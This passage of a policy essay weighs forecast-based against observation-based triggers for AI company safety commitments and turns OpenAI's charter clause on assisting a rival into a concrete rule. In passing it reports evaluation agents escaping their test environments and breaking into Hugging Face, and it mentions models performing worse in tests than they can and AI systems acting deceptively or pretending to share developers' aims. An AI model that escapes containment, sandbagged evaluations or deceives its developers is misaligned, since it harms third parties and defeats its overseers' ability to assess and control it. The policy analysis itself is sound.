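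The main objection is that an observation may come too late. OpenAI's evaluation agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks before the company found that Astra might have critical cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. In one escape, they broke into Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, so waiting for a model to reach the highest threshold would not have prevented the damage. A model might also perform worse in a test than it can in use, or do harm before anyone tests it.

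Whether a company can wait for a test result depends on how long its response takes. If it can withdraw a model within a day, it may be able to wait. If better security takes two years to build and models go from the first warning sign to the dangerous capability in six months, work that starts at the warning sign finishes 18 months too late, so the company has to start on the basis of a forecast. Forecasts are most useful for triggering slow preparations, and observations for triggering actions that a company can take quickly or can't undo.

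### Honouring promises nobody wrote

Some advocates of a pause think companies should act as if they had written strict if-then commitments years ago. They argue that a sensible person in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI systems showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share their developers' aims. AI systems have since done this, or come close, so these advocates think companies should pause until safety researchers agree on what to do and the companies have done it. On this view, doubt about whether a system has really crossed a line doesn't justify continuing, because companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

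People get used to each new capability, and a company can keep deciding that the last threshold was the wrong one. The proposal addresses this problem because asking people what they would have promised in 2020 can help them notice that their standards have slipped.

People knew less in 2020 about which signs would matter. Karnofsky notes that even in 2023 and 2024, AI companies published thresholds with little explanation of how they had chosen them. A threshold can also prove too low, for instance if many models pass it without causing the harm its author feared. And since nobody wrote down promises in 2020 to act at a given threshold, critics today can choose thresholds that AI has already passed, while a company can imagine having promised something more convenient.

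Companies' written promises avoid this last problem. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the critical level, and used it to slow Astra's development in 2026. A company that thinks an old threshold was a mistake could publish its reasons and a replacement before a model crosses the old one. Abandoning a threshold after a model has crossed it deserves more suspicion.

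### OpenAI's clause as a usable rule

The table rewrites OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | 2018 charter | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A careful rival builds AGI first | A named rival is first to have a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
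| Window | The next two years | Two years from each quarterly forecast |
| Forecaster | Nobody named | Three groups with no stake in either company |
| Trigger threshold | Better than even | At least two of the three above 50 percent in two successive quarters |
| Who declares it met | Nobody named | An outside panel that OpenAI cannot dismiss |
| Early step | None | At 25 percent, publish the forecasts and negotiate terms with the rival |
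| Main step | Stop competing and start assisting | Pause the training of more capable models and lend the rival safety staff |
| Irreversible step | Not separated | Share confidential research only after the rival's system passes a demanding test and the panel confirms the trigger six months later |
| Standing down | None | Resume when at least two of the three forecasts are below 35 percent |
| Review | None | Every two years, with 12 months' notice of looser terms |

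The observed test applies only to the irreversible step, so a late result would delay sharing secrets but not the pause. The window still moves forward because the purpose is to notice when a rival is close, but it moves once a quarter instead of every day.

If the true probability were 60 percent and the forecasters' errors were independent, the rule would go off at the first opportunity 87 percent of the time. In practice, the choice of forecasters could matter more than these error rates. On the easier question of whether anybody will build AGI by the end of 2028, Lifland's group would probably have put the chance above 50 percent in late 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and Metaculus users had given much later dates, so two of the three would have been below the threshold. Replacing Metaculus users with a second member of Lifland's group might reverse the result while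 adding very little new information.

The panel would also have to decide whether the rival deserved help. It could check whether the rival admits outside evaluators, publishes its test results and has promised to pause if its own models become too dangerous. A company could do all three and still intend to use AGI in ways that OpenAI's founders would have opposed. If two careful rivals were about level, a few points' difference between their forecasts would be a poor reason to choose one, and a joint pause might be better than helping either.

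The levels of 25, 50 and 35 percent are also judgements. Under the cost-loss rule, they depend on how much would be lost if OpenAI dropped out unnecessarily, and how much safer the world would be with one fewer company in the race. Someone who thinks OpenAI is more careful than its rivals would set all three levels higher, and OpenAI's leaders have an obvious incentive to think it is.
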